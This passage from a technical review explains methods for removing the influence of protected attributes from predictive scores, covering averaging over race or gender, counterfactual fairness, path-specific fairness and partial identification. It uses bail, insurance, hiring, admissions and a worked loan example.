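Black men make up 76% of the sample. Most of the improvement comes from leaving race out, which adds almost 6 points, and averaging adds another 0.9. The advantage shrinks as courts release more people. At a 70% release rate, the colorblinding model is 0.4 points ahead of the model that leaves race out, and the minorities-as-whites model is slightly behind it.

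Yang and Dobbie estimate that, compared with leaving race out, their two algorithms would have released about 3,500 and 3,100 more Black defendants over the five years, and that colorblinding would have led to 76 more missed court dates. These estimates look about twice as high as they should be. They match the percentage differences multiplied by all 379,048 cases that had a bail hearing, but the courts would release only half of those defendants under this policy. The corrected figures would be roughly 1,700, 1,500 and 38.

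Accuracy falls only a tiny amount by either measure. One reason is that none of the models predicts well. Even the one with race explains only 4.5% of the variation in who misses court. The data contain outcomes only for people judges released, so the simulation results may not apply to the defendants judges detained.

### Insurance prices and biased hiring records

Insurers face the same problem with prices, since EU law forbids them to charge men and women differently. Lindholm and colleagues describe their procedure as essentially the same as Pope and Sydnor's, but they add a probabilistic justification and deal with a side effect on total premiums. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) credits Lindholm and colleagues with the first mathematical definitions of direct and indirect discrimination. By their definitions, a price avoids direct discrimination if it is a function of the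 permitted inputs alone. It avoids indirect discrimination if, in addition, the calculation treats those inputs as independent of the protected ones.

Their simplest example is an invented health insurer with 589 units of exposure, roughly policy-years:

| | Women: claims / exposure | Men: claims / exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 32 / 133 | 4 / 24 |
| Non-smokers | 28 / 131 | 48 / 301 |

An insurer that ignores gender would charge smokers for 36/157 = 0.229 claims a year. But 85% of the smokers are women, who claim more often whether or not they smoke, so part of that figure is due to gender. Women account for 44.8% of total exposure. If the insurer averages women's and men's claim rates using that share for both smokers and non-smokers, the smokers' figure falls to 0.200 and the non-smokers' rises from 0.176 to 0.184.

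In a more elaborate simulation, flexible models inferred a missing variable from the others. Lindholm and colleagues generated records for 100,000 policyholders, in which 80% of smokers were women and only women between 20 and 40 had claims related to childbirth. When the team trained neural networks without gender, the resulting prices included more for childbirth if the policyholder smoked, because smokers were more likely to be women. When the team trained the networks with gender and averaged it out, the prices came close to the correct averaged ones. A cruder model that captured childbirth claims badly gave less accurate prices, but averaging still stopped it from using smoking to infer gender.

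Averaging does not always favour the group with the higher share of a trait. If most smokers were men, who claim less, a model without gender would understate the cost of smoking. Averaging would then raise smokers' prices.

As a side effect, averaging can change the total. In the small example, the averaged prices cover only 110.77 claims, although policyholders made 112. This cannot happen when the effects of the variables add up, which is why the loan scores keep their mean of 0.562. Otherwise, the insurer has to correct the difference. It can add or subtract the same amount for every price, although subtracting may push some prices below zero, or it can scale all prices by the same factor. It can also adjust the weights. In the example, raising the weight for women from 44.8% to 48.3% restores the total. Lindholm and colleagues suggest that, of the weights that restore the total, the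 insurer choose those closest to the proportions in the real population.

Averaging stops an insurer from using smoking as a clue to gender, but it can leave indirect effects of gender in the price. If being a woman made someone more likely to smoke, women would still pay more on average, because smoking would still raise the price. Some later papers overstate what averaging does. For example, *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes the averaged price as removing both the direct and the indirect causal effects of a sensitive attribute. In a follow-up note, *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022), Lindholm and colleagues give an example in which the natural price meets none of the three most popular group fairness criteria.

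The insurer also needs to know its customers' protected attributes to fit the model, though not to quote a price. Insurers can usually learn a customer's gender, but many customers would find questions about religion or sexual orientation intrusive, and some would not answer truthfully.

Grabowicz and co-authors apply the same average to training data that record unfair decisions, whereas the insurer's records show real claims. Their summary, *How to train models that do not propagate discrimination?* (2022), describes a hypothetical company whose past hiring decisions depended partly on race. A model trained on those decisions without race favours or penalises applicants for having attended a public or a private college. The type of college played no part in the original decisions but correlates with race. If the company includes race in training, the model can attribute the unfair part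 of the decisions to race, and averaging then removes that part. The model still uses the type of degree, which may be relevant to the job, whereas methods that force equal hiring rates would suppress the degree as well.

Averaging over race works as long as the unfairness entered through race directly. Suppose past managers had also undervalued two-year degrees because many Black applicants held them. The model would learn this penalty as an effect of the degree, and averaging over race would not remove it. The summary assumes that the company has all the information needed to model the past decisions accurately.

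### CAFP and the claim of equal approval rates

Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, offer a stripped-down version for finished classifiers with a two-valued protected attribute. Their method, Counterfactual Averaging for Fair Predictions, asks the model for two scores, one with the attribute set to 0 and one with it set to 1, and takes the midpoint:

g(x) = ½ [f(x, 0) + f(x, 1)]

A company can do this with a vendor's model, as long as the model accepts the attribute as an input and returns scores. The company does not need to know the attribute of the person it is scoring. The method is called "counterfactual" only because it flips that one input. Arévalo and Oliva do not try to work out how the person's other characteristics would have differed.

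The formula is the general average with both weights set to one half, whatever the real group sizes. In the loan example, equal weights on high and low income give 0.65 for a clean record and 0.45 for a missed payment. The second score exactly meets the lender's threshold, so the lender would approve everyone. With the population weights of 45% and 55%, it would refuse 36.5% of applicants. The example is sensitive to small changes in the weights, but it shows that equal weights are a policy choice too.

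Arévalo and Oliva claim that under mild assumptions their method achieves perfect demographic parity, meaning equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. The proof assumes that the groups are the same size and that the other inputs are independent of the protected attribute. Only independence is needed, because if the inputs have the same distribution in both groups, any score computed from those inputs alone does too, whatever the group sizes. Deleting the attribute and refitting would therefore also achieve parity.

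That assumption is strong, and it fails whenever the variable has a proxy. In the loan example, 80% of high earners have a clean record but only 50% of low earners do. After the lender averages out income with the population weights, it approves 80% of high earners and 50% of low earners, a gap of 30 points.

Arévalo and Oliva's experiments show the same pattern. They tested three kinds of model on census records (with sex as the attribute), on the COMPAS data about reoffending (race) and on German credit data (age above or below 25). For logistic regression, the gap between groups in the rate of favourable predictions fell from 18.7 to 11.6 percentage points on the census records, from 23.6 to 16.3 on COMPAS and from 10.7 to 5.1 on the credit data. For a random forest on the census records, it fell only from 19.3 to 18.4. The forest probably relied on proxies for sex, leaving the sex column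 itself with little influence to remove. The method doesn't equalise the rates, but it never lowered accuracy by more than about 0.6 percentage points.

Another of their theorems, on error rates, states that among people with the same true outcome, the remaining difference between the groups' average scores is at most half the average change in score when the attribute flips. They suggest that a company could use this limit to certify a model. The lender's original formula is a counterexample. It ignores group, so flipping group doesn't change the score, the limit is zero, and the company would certify that the formula has no such disparity. Yet among applicants who would repay, the average score is 0.68 in A and 0.58 in B, and the lender approves 90% of those in A and 79% of those in B.

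### Where averaging goes wrong

**Some combinations of inputs don't exist.** To average out gender, an insurer has to score every customer as both a man and a woman. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of a customer with a degree from a girls' college. No man has one, so there are no data for estimating a man's score. The insurer could give women all the weight in the average, but this stops working if other customers attended a boys' college. It could also drop the college information, or assume that gender has the same proportional effect at every college, though nobody can check that assumption.

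Rare combinations cause a milder form of the same problem. In the smoking example, the insurer has only 24 units of exposure for male smokers, with 4 claims, but the averaging formula gives their claim rate a weight of 55% in the price for all smokers. One more claim from a male smoker would raise that price from 0.200 to 0.223 and undo most of the adjustment. If the insurer ignored gender, the same claim would raise the price only from 0.229 to 0.236. The stronger the link between the chosen variable and the other inputs, the more the average relies on the cases with the least data, and the more reason an organisation has to remove the variable's influence.

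**The variable may change what the other inputs mean.** Suppose a missed payment lowered a high earner's chance of repaying by only 0.05, because the cause is usually forgetfulness, and a low earner's by 0.35. Averaging would subtract 0.45 × 0.05 + 0.55 × 0.35 = 0.215 from the score of everyone with a missed payment, which is too much for high earners and too little for low earners. It would also make the lender too optimistic overall, because three quarters of applicants with a missed payment are low earners, but the formula gives low earners a weight of only 55%. The average score would be 0.557, while only 53.4% of applicants would repay.

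The New York data contain interactions of this kind. A property charge lowers the predicted risk of missing court by 1.3 points in the model for all defendants but raises it by 2.6 points in the model for white defendants. Being ten years older lowers the risk by 2.6 points in the first model and 1.2 in the second. Yang and Dobbie note that a model with separate weights for each race would predict better, but they reject it because it would treat defendants who differ only in race differently. Averaging such a model over race would remove that objection, but each defendant would then get a blend of two predictions, one of which may describe people like them poorly.

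**The model may not have learned the variable's effect correctly.** Averaging can remove only the influence that the model assigns to v itself. Gillis's lasso experiments, described in the previous section, show how training can assign part of v's effect to other inputs. If the lasso cuts the lender's weight on income to 0.10, averaging out income leaves two thirds of the proxy effect in the penalty for a missed payment.

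In *Challenges to eliminating protected characteristics from credit decisions*, Gillis raises a more basic objection. The method assumes that the weight on race measures what race contributes. But lenders train these algorithms only to predict, and many different sets of weights can do that about equally well. Gillis concludes that regulators should look at how prices change for minority borrowers instead of trying to make the inputs neutral.

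Yang and Dobbie reply that the method needs only a small change. The developer can first subtract from each input whatever race predicts about it, then train the algorithm on the cleaned inputs without race, so that whether to use race is no longer left to the algorithm. This reply is weak for flexible models. Suppose the payment record is coded 1 for a missed payment and 0 for a clean one, and the developer subtracts the average for the applicant's income level. High earners now have a value of −0.2 or 0.8, and low earners have −0.5 or 0.5. A decision tree could infer each applicant's income level from these values, much as the pretrained model in the previous section recovered the sensitive attribute. The lender would also have to know each new applicant's income to do the subtraction, which loses one of the main advantages of averaging.

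Their other suggestion, training only on white defendants, avoids both problems. Race does not vary in the training data, so no input can act as a proxy for it. This method requires enough data on white defendants, and it assumes that the relationships in that group hold for everyone else, which the property charges in New York suggest is sometimes false.

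## Computing what the score would have been for the same person

After the lender averages out income, a missed payment still lowers every applicant's score by 0.20. Some low earners missed a payment only because they ran out of money, so part of that penalty is still for having a low income. To remove this part, the lender has to use counterfactual scores, in which the payment record changes along with income.

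### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned this idea into a formal requirement. A decision is fair to a person if it is the same in the actual world and in a world where that person belonged to a different group. For someone with value a of the chosen variable A and other inputs x, a prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

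for every prediction y and every other value a′. U stands for the person's background factors, and A←a′ means setting A to a′ and letting the consequences follow. Both sides of the equation concern the same person. This makes the requirement stricter than a zero average effect. If a higher income would help half of all applicants and hurt the other half equally, the average effect would be zero, but every one of those decisions would depend on income.

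The computation takes three steps:

1. **Infer the background factors.** The lender knows that an applicant has a low income and a missed payment. It works out how likely it is that she was short of money, and how likely that she forgets bills whatever she earns.
2. **Change the variable.** In its causal model, the lender sets her income to high and leaves the background factors alone.
3. **Recompute the consequences.** The lender works out her new payment record and then her new score. If several sets of background factors are possible, it weights the results by their probabilities.

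A model can violate the requirement without using the chosen variable. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer whose aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. People of one race prefer red cars too, but they drive no more aggressively than others. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars will overcharge people of that race. In a linear version of the example, adding race to the regression solves the problem, because the regression then adjusts for the preference for red cars that is unrelated to aggression. So unlike an averaged score, a counterfactually fair score may require the organisation to know each person's value of the chosen variable.

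Arévalo and Oliva use the same term for a weaker test, in which only the attribute itself changes.

The simplest way to meet the full requirement is to use only inputs that the chosen variable does not affect. If the lender wants to remove income, it cannot use the payment record, but it can use group, which is a cause of income rather than an effect. The lender could give everyone in A a score of 0.616 and everyone in B a score of 0.508, and changing anyone's income would not change their score. Kusner and colleagues anticipate this kind of result and attribute it to the choice of protected variables. They say the list should normally include the causes of any variable on it. Adding group to the list would leave the lender with no inputs.

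Race and sex affect so many other variables that Kusner and colleagues allow predictions from inferred background factors. They tried two versions on records of 21,790 US law students. In the first, they assumed that a hidden "knowledge" variable, unrelated to race or sex, influences college grades, entrance exam scores and first-year law grades. In the second, they subtracted the part of college grades and exam scores that race and sex predict, and used the remainders. The typical error in predicting first-year grades was 0.929 for the first version and 0.918 for the second, compared with 0.873 for a model with every input and 0.894 for one without race and sex.

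The loss of accuracy is modest, but the method relies on a strong assumption. If unequal schooling left some students knowing less, the first version would still treat knowledge as equally distributed across races and attribute the whole gap in exam scores to race. A law school might defend that assumption as a policy, but it couldn't confirm from the data that the assumption is true.

### The loan example

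To apply the three steps, the lender needs an assumption about who misses payments and why. Suppose that 20% of people always miss a payment, 30% miss one only if their income is low, and 50% never do. If these types are equally common at every income and in both groups, they reproduce the known rates of 20% among high earners and 50% among low earners. For each type, the lender can average the scores at the two incomes, using the population weights of 45% and 55%:

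| Type | Share | On a high income | On a low income | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always misses | 20% | Missed, 0.60 | Missed, 0.30 | 0.435 |
| Misses only on a low income | 30% | Clean, 0.80 | Missed, 0.30 | 0.525 |
| Never misses | 50% | Clean, 0.80 | Clean, 0.50 | 0.635 |

If the lender knew everyone's type, it would approve the second and third types, which make up 80% of each group, and no decision would depend on income.

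But the lender sees only incomes and payment records, so it has to guess each person's type. A high earner with a missed payment must be someone who always misses. A low earner with a missed payment could be of the first type (40%) or the second (60%), so the expected score is 0.4 × 0.435 + 0.6 × 0.525 = 0.489.

| Applicant | Possible types | Original score | New score | New decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
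| High income, clean record | 62.5% never, 37.5% only on low income | 0.80 | 0.594 | Approve |
| High income, missed payment | Always | 0.60 | 0.435 | Refuse |
| Low income, clean record | Never | 0.50 | 0.635 | Approve |
| Low income, missed payment | 40% always, 60% only on low income | 0.30 | 0.489 | Approve |

The lender now approves 88% of A and 94% of B. It approves every low earner but only 80% of high earners, so the gap by income has reversed. The decision still depends on income. If someone always misses payments, the lender gives them the benefit of the doubt and approves the loan when their income is low, but refuses it when their income is high.

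A score based on the type itself meets the requirement, but the lender has only an estimate of the type. The algorithm Kusner and colleagues propose also outputs an expected value of this kind, so it can have the same problem whenever the data do not fully determine the background factors.

The new rule also costs the lender money. It refuses applicants who have a 0.60 probability of repaying and accepts others who have a 0.30 probability. Among approved applicants, the share who would repay falls from 66% to 56%.

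### Averaging over counterfactual inputs

Kusner and colleagues train a new predictor, but Wang, Sridhar and Blei (2019) adjust an already trained one in *Equal Opportunity and Affirmative Action via Counterfactual Predictions*. They simulated 5,000 applicants to a university whose admissions committee favoured men. Being male also added two points to an applicant's test score, as it might if men had better access to test preparation. A model trained on the committee's decisions learned to favour men too.

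Their first adjustment averages out sex, using the formula from the previous section. The second also adjusts the test score. It takes the difference between an applicant's score and the average for their own sex and adds it to the average for the other sex. A woman who scored 85 would have scored 87 as a man, and a man who scored 85 would have scored 83 as a woman. The university then averages the sex-neutral predictions for the actual and counterfactual test scores.

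| Applicant | Original | Sex averaged out | Test score also adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman who scored 85 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Man who scored 85 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Woman who scored 65 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

(The midpoint of 0.67 and 0.84 is 0.755, so the published 0.77 is slightly high. The algorithm uses random draws, which may explain the difference.)

The first adjustment gives a man and a woman with equal test scores the same chance of admission, and the second gives the woman a better chance. Wang and colleagues call the first result "equal opportunity" and the second "affirmative action", their name for counterfactual fairness. The published version, *Adjusting Machine Learning Decisions for Equal Opportunity and Counterfactual Fairness* (2023), renames the first "equal counterfactual opportunity". A university generally has to choose between them, because a rule that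 corrects test scores for sex cannot also ignore sex when test scores are equal.

Wang and colleagues claim that both adjustments are optimal. Their first theorem is that, of all rules meeting the first criterion, averaging stays closest to the original model. In the proof, they assume that sex and test scores are statistically independent, which is not true in their own example. In the loan example, where income and payment records are related, refitting the model without income gives scores closer to the original ones than averaging does.

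The second theorem is correct but weak. It measures closeness only by the overall distribution of decisions, so the adjusted rule counts as optimal simply for admitting the same share of applicants as the averaged rule. A lottery that gave every applicant a chance of admission equal to that share would also satisfy the theorem.

The admission rate is guaranteed to stay the same only if scores are treated as probabilities and decisions are drawn at random. With a fixed threshold of 0.45, the lender approves 63.5% of applicants after averaging out income, and 91% after also adjusting payment records by inferred type. The average score is 0.562 in both cases, but more applicants pass after the second adjustment because it pulls scores towards that average, which is above the threshold.

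Wang and colleagues also tested their adjustments on real data. For the census records, the chosen variables were sex and race, and the model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. The gap in this table is the average difference between predictions for the advantaged and disadvantaged versions of the same person, with other inputs changed accordingly:

| Rule | Counterfactual gap, in points | Accuracy |
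|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.2 | 78.6% |
| Refitted without sex and race | 14.8 | 77.3% |
| Sex and race averaged out | 14.1 | 77.4% |
| Other inputs also adjusted | 0 | 77.1% |
| Kusner and colleagues' method | 0 | 75.1% |

Deleting or averaging out the variables barely reduced this gap, which suggests that most of it came through other inputs. Adjusting those inputs as well lowered accuracy by only another 0.3 points. On German credit data, accuracy fell from 64.7% to 64.3%, compared with 63.5% for Kusner and colleagues' method. On the COMPAS data, the two methods were equally accurate, but both were well below the original model.

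Wang and colleagues used the same causal model to adjust the predictions and to measure the gap, so the gap was guaranteed to be zero. This result shows that the algorithm does what they intended, but the gap would be zero even if the causal model were wrong.

### Combining factual and counterfactual scores

Wang and colleagues' method combines every version of a person's inputs with every value of the chosen variable, including combinations that would never occur for that person. For someone who misses payments only on a low income, it uses a score for a high earner with a missed payment. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, leave such combinations out. They take the model's score for the actual person and its score for the counterfactual person, and weight them by how common each value of the chosen variable is:

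g(x, a) = P(a) f(x, a) + P(a′) f(x_{a′}, a′)

Here x_{a′} is the set of inputs the person would have had with the value a′.

Both methods give the same results for the lender's formula, because its terms are added together. They differ if the effect of a missed payment on the score depends on income. Suppose, as in the previous section, that a missed payment lowers a high earner's score by 0.05 and a low earner's by 0.35. Someone who would miss payments only on a low income would then score 0.80 on a high income and 0.15 on a low one. Zhou and colleagues' formula gives 0.45 × 0.80 + 0.55 × 0.15 = 0.443, which is also the share of such people who would repay. Wang and colleagues' method gives 0.517. The lender would refuse this person at 0.443 but approve them at 0.517.

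Zhou and colleagues prove that their formula gives the most accurate counterfactually fair predictions if the original model is the best possible one and two assumptions about the background factors hold. The factors must be independent of the chosen variable, and they must be exactly recoverable from the person's inputs and value of the chosen variable. The loan example breaks the second assumption, because a low earner with a missed payment could be either of two types. Wang and colleagues also rely on this assumption in their proof of counterfactual fairness, because they assume that the actual and counterfactual inputs give the same information about a person.

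If both assumptions hold, nobody can avoid a certain loss of accuracy. For squared error and a chosen variable with two values, Zhou and colleagues show that the minimum increase is

P(a) P(a′) × average over people of (expected outcome under a − expected outcome under a′)²

Suppose the lender did know everyone's type. Switching income changes the chance of repayment by 0.50 for those who miss payments only on a low income, and by 0.30 for everyone else. The average squared difference is 0.138, so the error rises by 0.45 × 0.55 × 0.138 = 0.034, from 0.206 to 0.240. This is only slightly better than giving every applicant the same score of 0.562, which would produce an error of 0.246. The fair scores do so little better because income strongly affects repayment in this example, and the lender cannot use that effect under counterfactual fairness.

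In practice, an organisation also has to estimate the counterfactual inputs. Zhou and colleagues show that if the estimates are off by at most ε, and the model's score changes by at most L for each unit of change in the inputs, then the remaining effect of the chosen variable is at most L × ε. Small errors therefore leave only a small effect in a smooth model, but there is no useful limit of this kind for a model whose score jumps at certain input values, such as a decision tree.

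Estimated counterfactuals can also look unlike anything in the training data. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding them to the data, labelled with the person's actual outcome, and then retraining or fine-tuning the model. This improved their results, but part of the appeal of post-processing is that it leaves the trained model unchanged.

On simulated data with known counterfactuals, their formula had the lowest error of the methods that removed the whole effect. They also used law school records to test the version with extra training, with gender as the chosen variable. Because nobody can observe a student's counterfactual grades, they trained a generative model on the real records and used it to produce artificial students, each with an actual and a counterfactual version. Their method had lower error and a smaller remaining effect of gender than two earlier methods, Kusner and colleagues'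 and one that averages a person's actual and counterfactual inputs before scoring them. The comparison is fair to all three methods, but it shows little about how well anyone could estimate real students' counterfactuals.

### Matching ranks among people of equal ability

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) adjusts scores without estimating each person's counterfactual inputs. In its example, where a model predicts students' grades, the method first infers each student's underlying ability. It then finds the percentile of a female student's predicted grade among women of the same ability, say the 70th, and the grade at that percentile among men of that ability. Her adjusted prediction is the average of the two grades, weighted by the size of each group. In the loan example, with known types in place of ability, this gives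 the same scores of 0.435, 0.525 and 0.635 as before.

The method uses a slightly different definition of a counterfactual. Kusner and colleagues' definition can keep all of a person's circumstances fixed, including bad luck. Generali Lince and colleagues keep only ability fixed and draw luck again at random, so a student distracted by a noisy neighbour might not have that neighbour in the counterfactual world. Under this definition, a model is counterfactually fair if, among people of equal ability, its predictions have the same distribution in every group. Whoever builds the model has to decide whether a hospital stay that led to a missed payment counts as luck or as part of the person.

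An organisation can apply the method to a vendor's model without records of actual outcomes, but it needs each person's group and a way to infer ability. It also needs a lot of data, because the method sorts people into narrow bands of ability and compares groups within each band. The guaranteed limit on unfairness shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of people, so halving the limit takes about eight times as many people. The researchers prove that no other method can estimate the best fair predictor at a faster rate under the same conditions.

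They also allow a partial correction, which mixes the original and fair scores. An equal mix leaves a quarter of the original unfairness and, in theory, loses a quarter as much accuracy as the full correction.

Their law school results depend heavily on how they inferred ability. With Kusner and colleagues' causal model, the adjustment removed 99% of the measured unfairness between Black and white students and raised prediction error by 5%. With a neural network instead, it removed 80% and raised error by 0.2%. In the second test, a method that matched the groups' overall grade distributions and ignored ability made the measured unfairness almost 17 times worse. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because the measure of unfairness changes with the inferred abilities. They acknowledge that bias may persist if inferred ability is still entangled with race.

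*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the requirement to models that return a set of plausible answers instead of a single one, so that changing the protected attribute should not change the set.

### When the data cannot settle the answer

The loan example has three types of people, but there might also be a fourth type who miss payments only on a high income, perhaps because they stop checking their bills when they have plenty of money. Suppose 3% of people are like this, 17% always miss, 33% miss only on a low income and 47% never do. High earners would still miss payments 20% of the time and low earners 50%, so the lender's records would look the same. But the expected score of a high earner with a missed payment would rise from 0.435 to 0.452, and the lender would approve everyone.

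*Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* (2021) explains that a counterfactual is non-identifiable when more than one answer fits the available data and assumptions, and that partial identification means working out the range of possible answers. Even experiments generally cannot disprove the equations behind a counterfactual, so Kusner and colleagues recommend treating those equations as provisional conjectures.

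According to *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023), researchers can still compute the relevant counterfactuals if hidden common causes link the protected attribute only to the other background variables in the model. If they link the attribute to a mediator or to the outcome, some of the counterfactuals become non-identifiable.

*Achieving Counterfactual Fairness for Causal Bandit* (2021), which studies algorithms that learn which action to choose, finds a simple range for the counterfactual score by trying every value of the inputs that the chosen variable affects. With a high income, a low earner who missed a payment might still have missed it or might have had a clean record, so her counterfactual score under the original formula is between 0.60 and 0.80. The known rates imply that a higher income would have prevented at least 60% of such missed payments, so the average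 counterfactual score for people in her position is between 0.72 and 0.80.

Even the wider range is enough to judge the original classifier. The lender refused her at 0.30 and would have approved her at any score in that range, which starts at 0.60, so the decision depended on her income, whatever type she is. Bounds can therefore show a violation without identifying the right corrected score. For a high earner with a missed payment, the range on a low income is 0.30 to 0.50. That range includes the threshold and the known rates don't narrow it, so it doesn't settle whether the decision depended on income.

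*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) describes a general version of this exercise. An analyst finds the lowest and highest unfairness among all the causal models that fit a set of assumptions. By relaxing an assumption step by step, the analyst can see when this range becomes too wide to be useful. In the loan example, the lender's decisions stop being reliable once about 3% of people might miss payments only if their income were high.

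In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) computed ranges for the COMPAS reoffending scores. Their algorithm first looks for causal graphs that fit the data, and the researchers discard those that conflict with background knowledge. The algorithm then samples many possible versions of the hidden factors and equations, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results.

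Some of the ranges are very wide. If a woman charged with a misdemeanour and with at most two prior offences had been a man, her chance of a high risk score would have been between 8 and 47 percentage points higher. For a woman facing the same charge with more than two priors, it would have been anywhere from 36 points lower to 7 points higher. The first range shows the direction of the effect, but neither is narrow enough to compute a corrected score with confidence.

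Rho and colleagues' result for race depends heavily on their graph. Black defendants were 25 points more likely than others to get a high score. The graph contained no causal route from race to the score, so COMPAS automatically counted as counterfactually fair with respect to race. Rho and colleagues attribute the gap to hidden common causes, such as where people live, but still consider it unfair. A critic could also question the graph, since it implies that a defendant's race has no effect on their criminal record, not even through policing. The bounds cover uncertainty about the hidden factors but, in this analysis, not about the graph.

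### Whether race and sex have counterfactuals

All these methods assume that "the same person with a different race" means something definite. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that it often doesn't, and consider three views of race. If race is a biological trait, like a gene for skin colour, one can imagine changing it and nothing else about the person, but Kasirzadeh and Smart regard this view as scientifically outdated. If races don't exist, as sceptics hold, there is nothing to change. And if race is a social position created by history and unequal power, changing it for one person while the rest of society stays the same may make no sense.

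Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to the arrows in the causal graph. They compare sex to religion, where certain beliefs and practices are part of being religious rather than effects of it. They argue that social patterns, such as which subjects women study and which careers they pursue, likewise help make sex the category it is. An arrow from "sex" to "choice of department" implies that sex would exist, and keep its causal powers, even without those patterns. If they are right, the second step of the computation has no separate sex variable to change.

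Kusner and colleagues reply that it is counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible even if all of them together are not. Experimenters already make one such change when they randomise the names on job applications, which alters the race an employer perceives. For their admissions example, Wang and colleagues answer more simply that changing an applicant's sex means imagining that the person was born a different sex.

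Kasirzadeh and Smart are not persuaded by the argument from perceived race, because people also disagree about what they perceive when they perceive race. This objection seems too strong when applied to experiments with names. Researchers can measure whether an employer calls back more applicants named Emily than Lakisha, and the result is informative without a full theory of race. But the experiment covers only one decision by one employer. A counterfactually fair admissions model has to estimate how a lifetime as a member of another race would have changed someone's grades, and experiments with names provide almost no evidence about that.

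Imagining the same person born a different race or sex is difficult because someone has to choose which facts stay the same. If a girl had been born a boy, she might have had the same parents and school, or might have gone to a boys' school. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that there is no neutral way to make these choices. They recommend that developers write down what they take race or sex to be, whom they consulted, what they hold fixed and why, and whether the answer would change under another approach. People affected by the model could then see which assumptions to challenge, though the counterfactuals would be no more certain.

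A lender that wants to remove the effect of income avoids most of this dispute, but it still has to specify which change in income it means. A pay rise last month would not remove a missed payment from two years ago. Ten years on a good salary might have prevented the missed payment, and a childhood in a rich family might have changed the applicant's habits as well. Each of these changes assigns people to the three types in different proportions, so each leads to different corrected scores.

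## Removing some causal routes and keeping others

Counterfactual fairness removes every effect of the chosen variable on the decision, which is often more than an organisation wants. Suppose the lender's groups A and B are men and women. Sex then affects the loan decision only through income, and the lender may think it reasonable to refuse people who are unlikely to repay, even if more of them are women than men.

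University admissions are the standard example. Berkeley once admitted a smaller share of women than of men to its graduate programmes, mainly because women applied to more competitive departments. After adjusting for department, women did slightly better than men. Chiappa (2019) argues in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* that the effect of sex through department choice is not unfair as far as the college is concerned. Treating equally qualified men and women differently when they apply to the same department would be unfair.

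### Three definitions of a permitted variable

A permitted variable may still influence decisions even if it is related to the chosen variable. Stuart Armstrong proposed a simple version of this idea in an online forum. Suppose a lender lists a few permitted variables T, such as income. Its classifier is fair if, among people with the same T, the output has no association with the protected attribute S.

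If the lender allows group membership to affect decisions through income, its original classifier passes, because it approves every high earner and half of all low earners in both groups. The 15-point gap between A and B is then acceptable. If the lender allows an effect through the payment record instead, the classifier fails, because among applicants with a missed payment it approves 37.5% of A and 14.6% of B.

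Armstrong wanted a test that a company could apply to a model too complicated to inspect, and this one needs only the decisions, S and T. But it does not show how an influence reaches the decision. If income is the chosen variable and the payment record is permitted, the classifier refitted without income passes, because it gives everyone with the same record the same score. Yet almost 0.10 of its 0.296 penalty for a missed payment exists because a missed payment is evidence of a low income.

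In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus and colleagues call a variable "resolving" if the protected attribute influences it in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. A classifier shows "unresolved discrimination" if some chain of causal arrows leads from the attribute to the score without passing through a resolving variable. In the loan example, every chain from group to score passes through income, so marking income as resolving rules out unresolved discrimination. Marking only the payment record would leave the chain that runs from group to income and then directly to the score.

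Kilbertus and colleagues prove that statistics on the attribute, inputs, predictions and outcomes are not always enough to determine whether a classifier has this fault, because two causal graphs can produce identical data even if only one contains an unresolved chain. Armstrong's test has the same limitation, so a lender that cares about causes has to justify the causal graph it assumes.

They also describe two starting points. A sceptic objects to every route from the attribute to the decision unless a resolving variable justifies it. The "benevolent" view accepts every route unless it passes through a variable already marked as a proxy. A sceptical lender who overlooks a resolving variable will therefore remove too many routes, while a benevolent one who overlooks a proxy will remove too few.

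In *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, Chockler and Halpern (2022) design a test for a regulator to run on a bank's model. The bank tells the regulator what the model's inputs are, how it calculates them and which ones it would like to use despite their link with a sensitive attribute. It must justify each request, much as it would argue business necessity in court. The regulator can submit cases to the model. For each applicant, she changes the sensitive attribute, recalculates the inputs and resets the permitted ones to their original values. The decision must stay the same for every applicant, not just on average.

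In the worst case, checking every possible applicant would take impractically long, because each additional yes-or-no input doubles the number of combinations. But checking one applicant is quick, so the regulator can test a large sample of real applicants.

This check would catch little by itself, because changing the entry for sex on a loan application leaves the entry for salary alone. The regulator therefore also looks for proxies among the inputs D that she has not permitted. For a threshold ε that she chooses, they must satisfy

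|P(S = s | T = t) − P(S = s | T = t, D = d)| / sd(S) < ε

where sd(S) is the standard deviation of S. With income permitted, the payment record adds no information about group, because 63.6% of low earners belong to B whether or not they have missed a payment. With nothing permitted, a missed payment raises the chance of belonging to B from 50% to 56.2%, a difference of 0.12 standard deviations. The published definition covers every subset of the permitted variables, including the empty one. Read literally, it could therefore flag the payment record even when income is permitted, although the stated aim is to flag only information that the permitted variables do not already give.

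The regulator also has to know how the bank calculates its inputs. Chockler and Halpern imagine a bank that gets permission to use salary and to convert all salaries into its own units. During the conversion, the bank sets the last digit of each salary to 0 for men and 1 for women. It could then base every decision on sex while appearing to use only salary.

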